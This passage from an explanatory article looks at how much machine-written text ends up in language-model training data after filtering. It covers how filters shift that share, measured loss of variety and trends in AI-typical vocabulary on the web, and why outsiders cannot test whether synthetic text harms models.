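Even if a quarter of web pages contain AI text, the share in a model's training data could be higher or lower, because developers filter the pages they collect. *Recycling the Web* notes that these filters often remove up to 99% of the text. If the share starts at 24%, a filter that keeps machine-written pages a quarter as often as human ones would reduce it to about 7%. A filter that selects for clean, fluent prose might keep machine-written pages twice as often as human ones, which would raise the share to about 39%.

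Developers can't simply remove all machine-written text. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that the origin of any single example is uncertain, and *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that any large web crawl must be presumed contaminated to an unknown degree. But developers can keep using older human-written pages, because Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, before ChatGPT. This makes the web closer to a loop that accumulates data than to one that replaces it.

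Unlike in a typical laboratory loop, people choose which machine-written text to publish on the web, and often edit it first. The surveys count a human-written article as AI text if a model has edited it, although the article may contain information that no model produced.

Machine-written pages seem to be less varied. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning was 33% higher between AI pages than between other pages. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. These are measurements of the web, however, and a model trained on a filtered mixture may not lose as much variety.

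Some known verbal habits of AI have become more common on the web, while others have held steady. In pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues counted about 26 uses per 10,000 words of AI-typical vocabulary such as "delve" and "tapestry", both at the start of 2024 and at the start of 2026. Em dashes roughly doubled over the same period, from 5.3 to 11.2. A loop that strengthened every habit should have increased both, but companies also train their models to avoid words that users have learned to recognise, so we can't tell from these counts whether any loop is operating.

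Dolezal and colleagues expect web contamination to matter for pretraining but probably not for later training, which mostly uses newly generated data. The goblin case shows that this newer data has its own risk, since the creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data came from OpenAI's models, not from the web.

A change in quality from one model to the next doesn't prove that synthetic text is harmful or harmless, because companies change the data, the training methods and the amount of computing power together. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspected machine-written text and one with human text of similar quality and subject matter in its place. Outsiders can't make this comparison using released models, because companies mostly don't disclose their training mixtures or the decoding settings used to generate their synthetic data.
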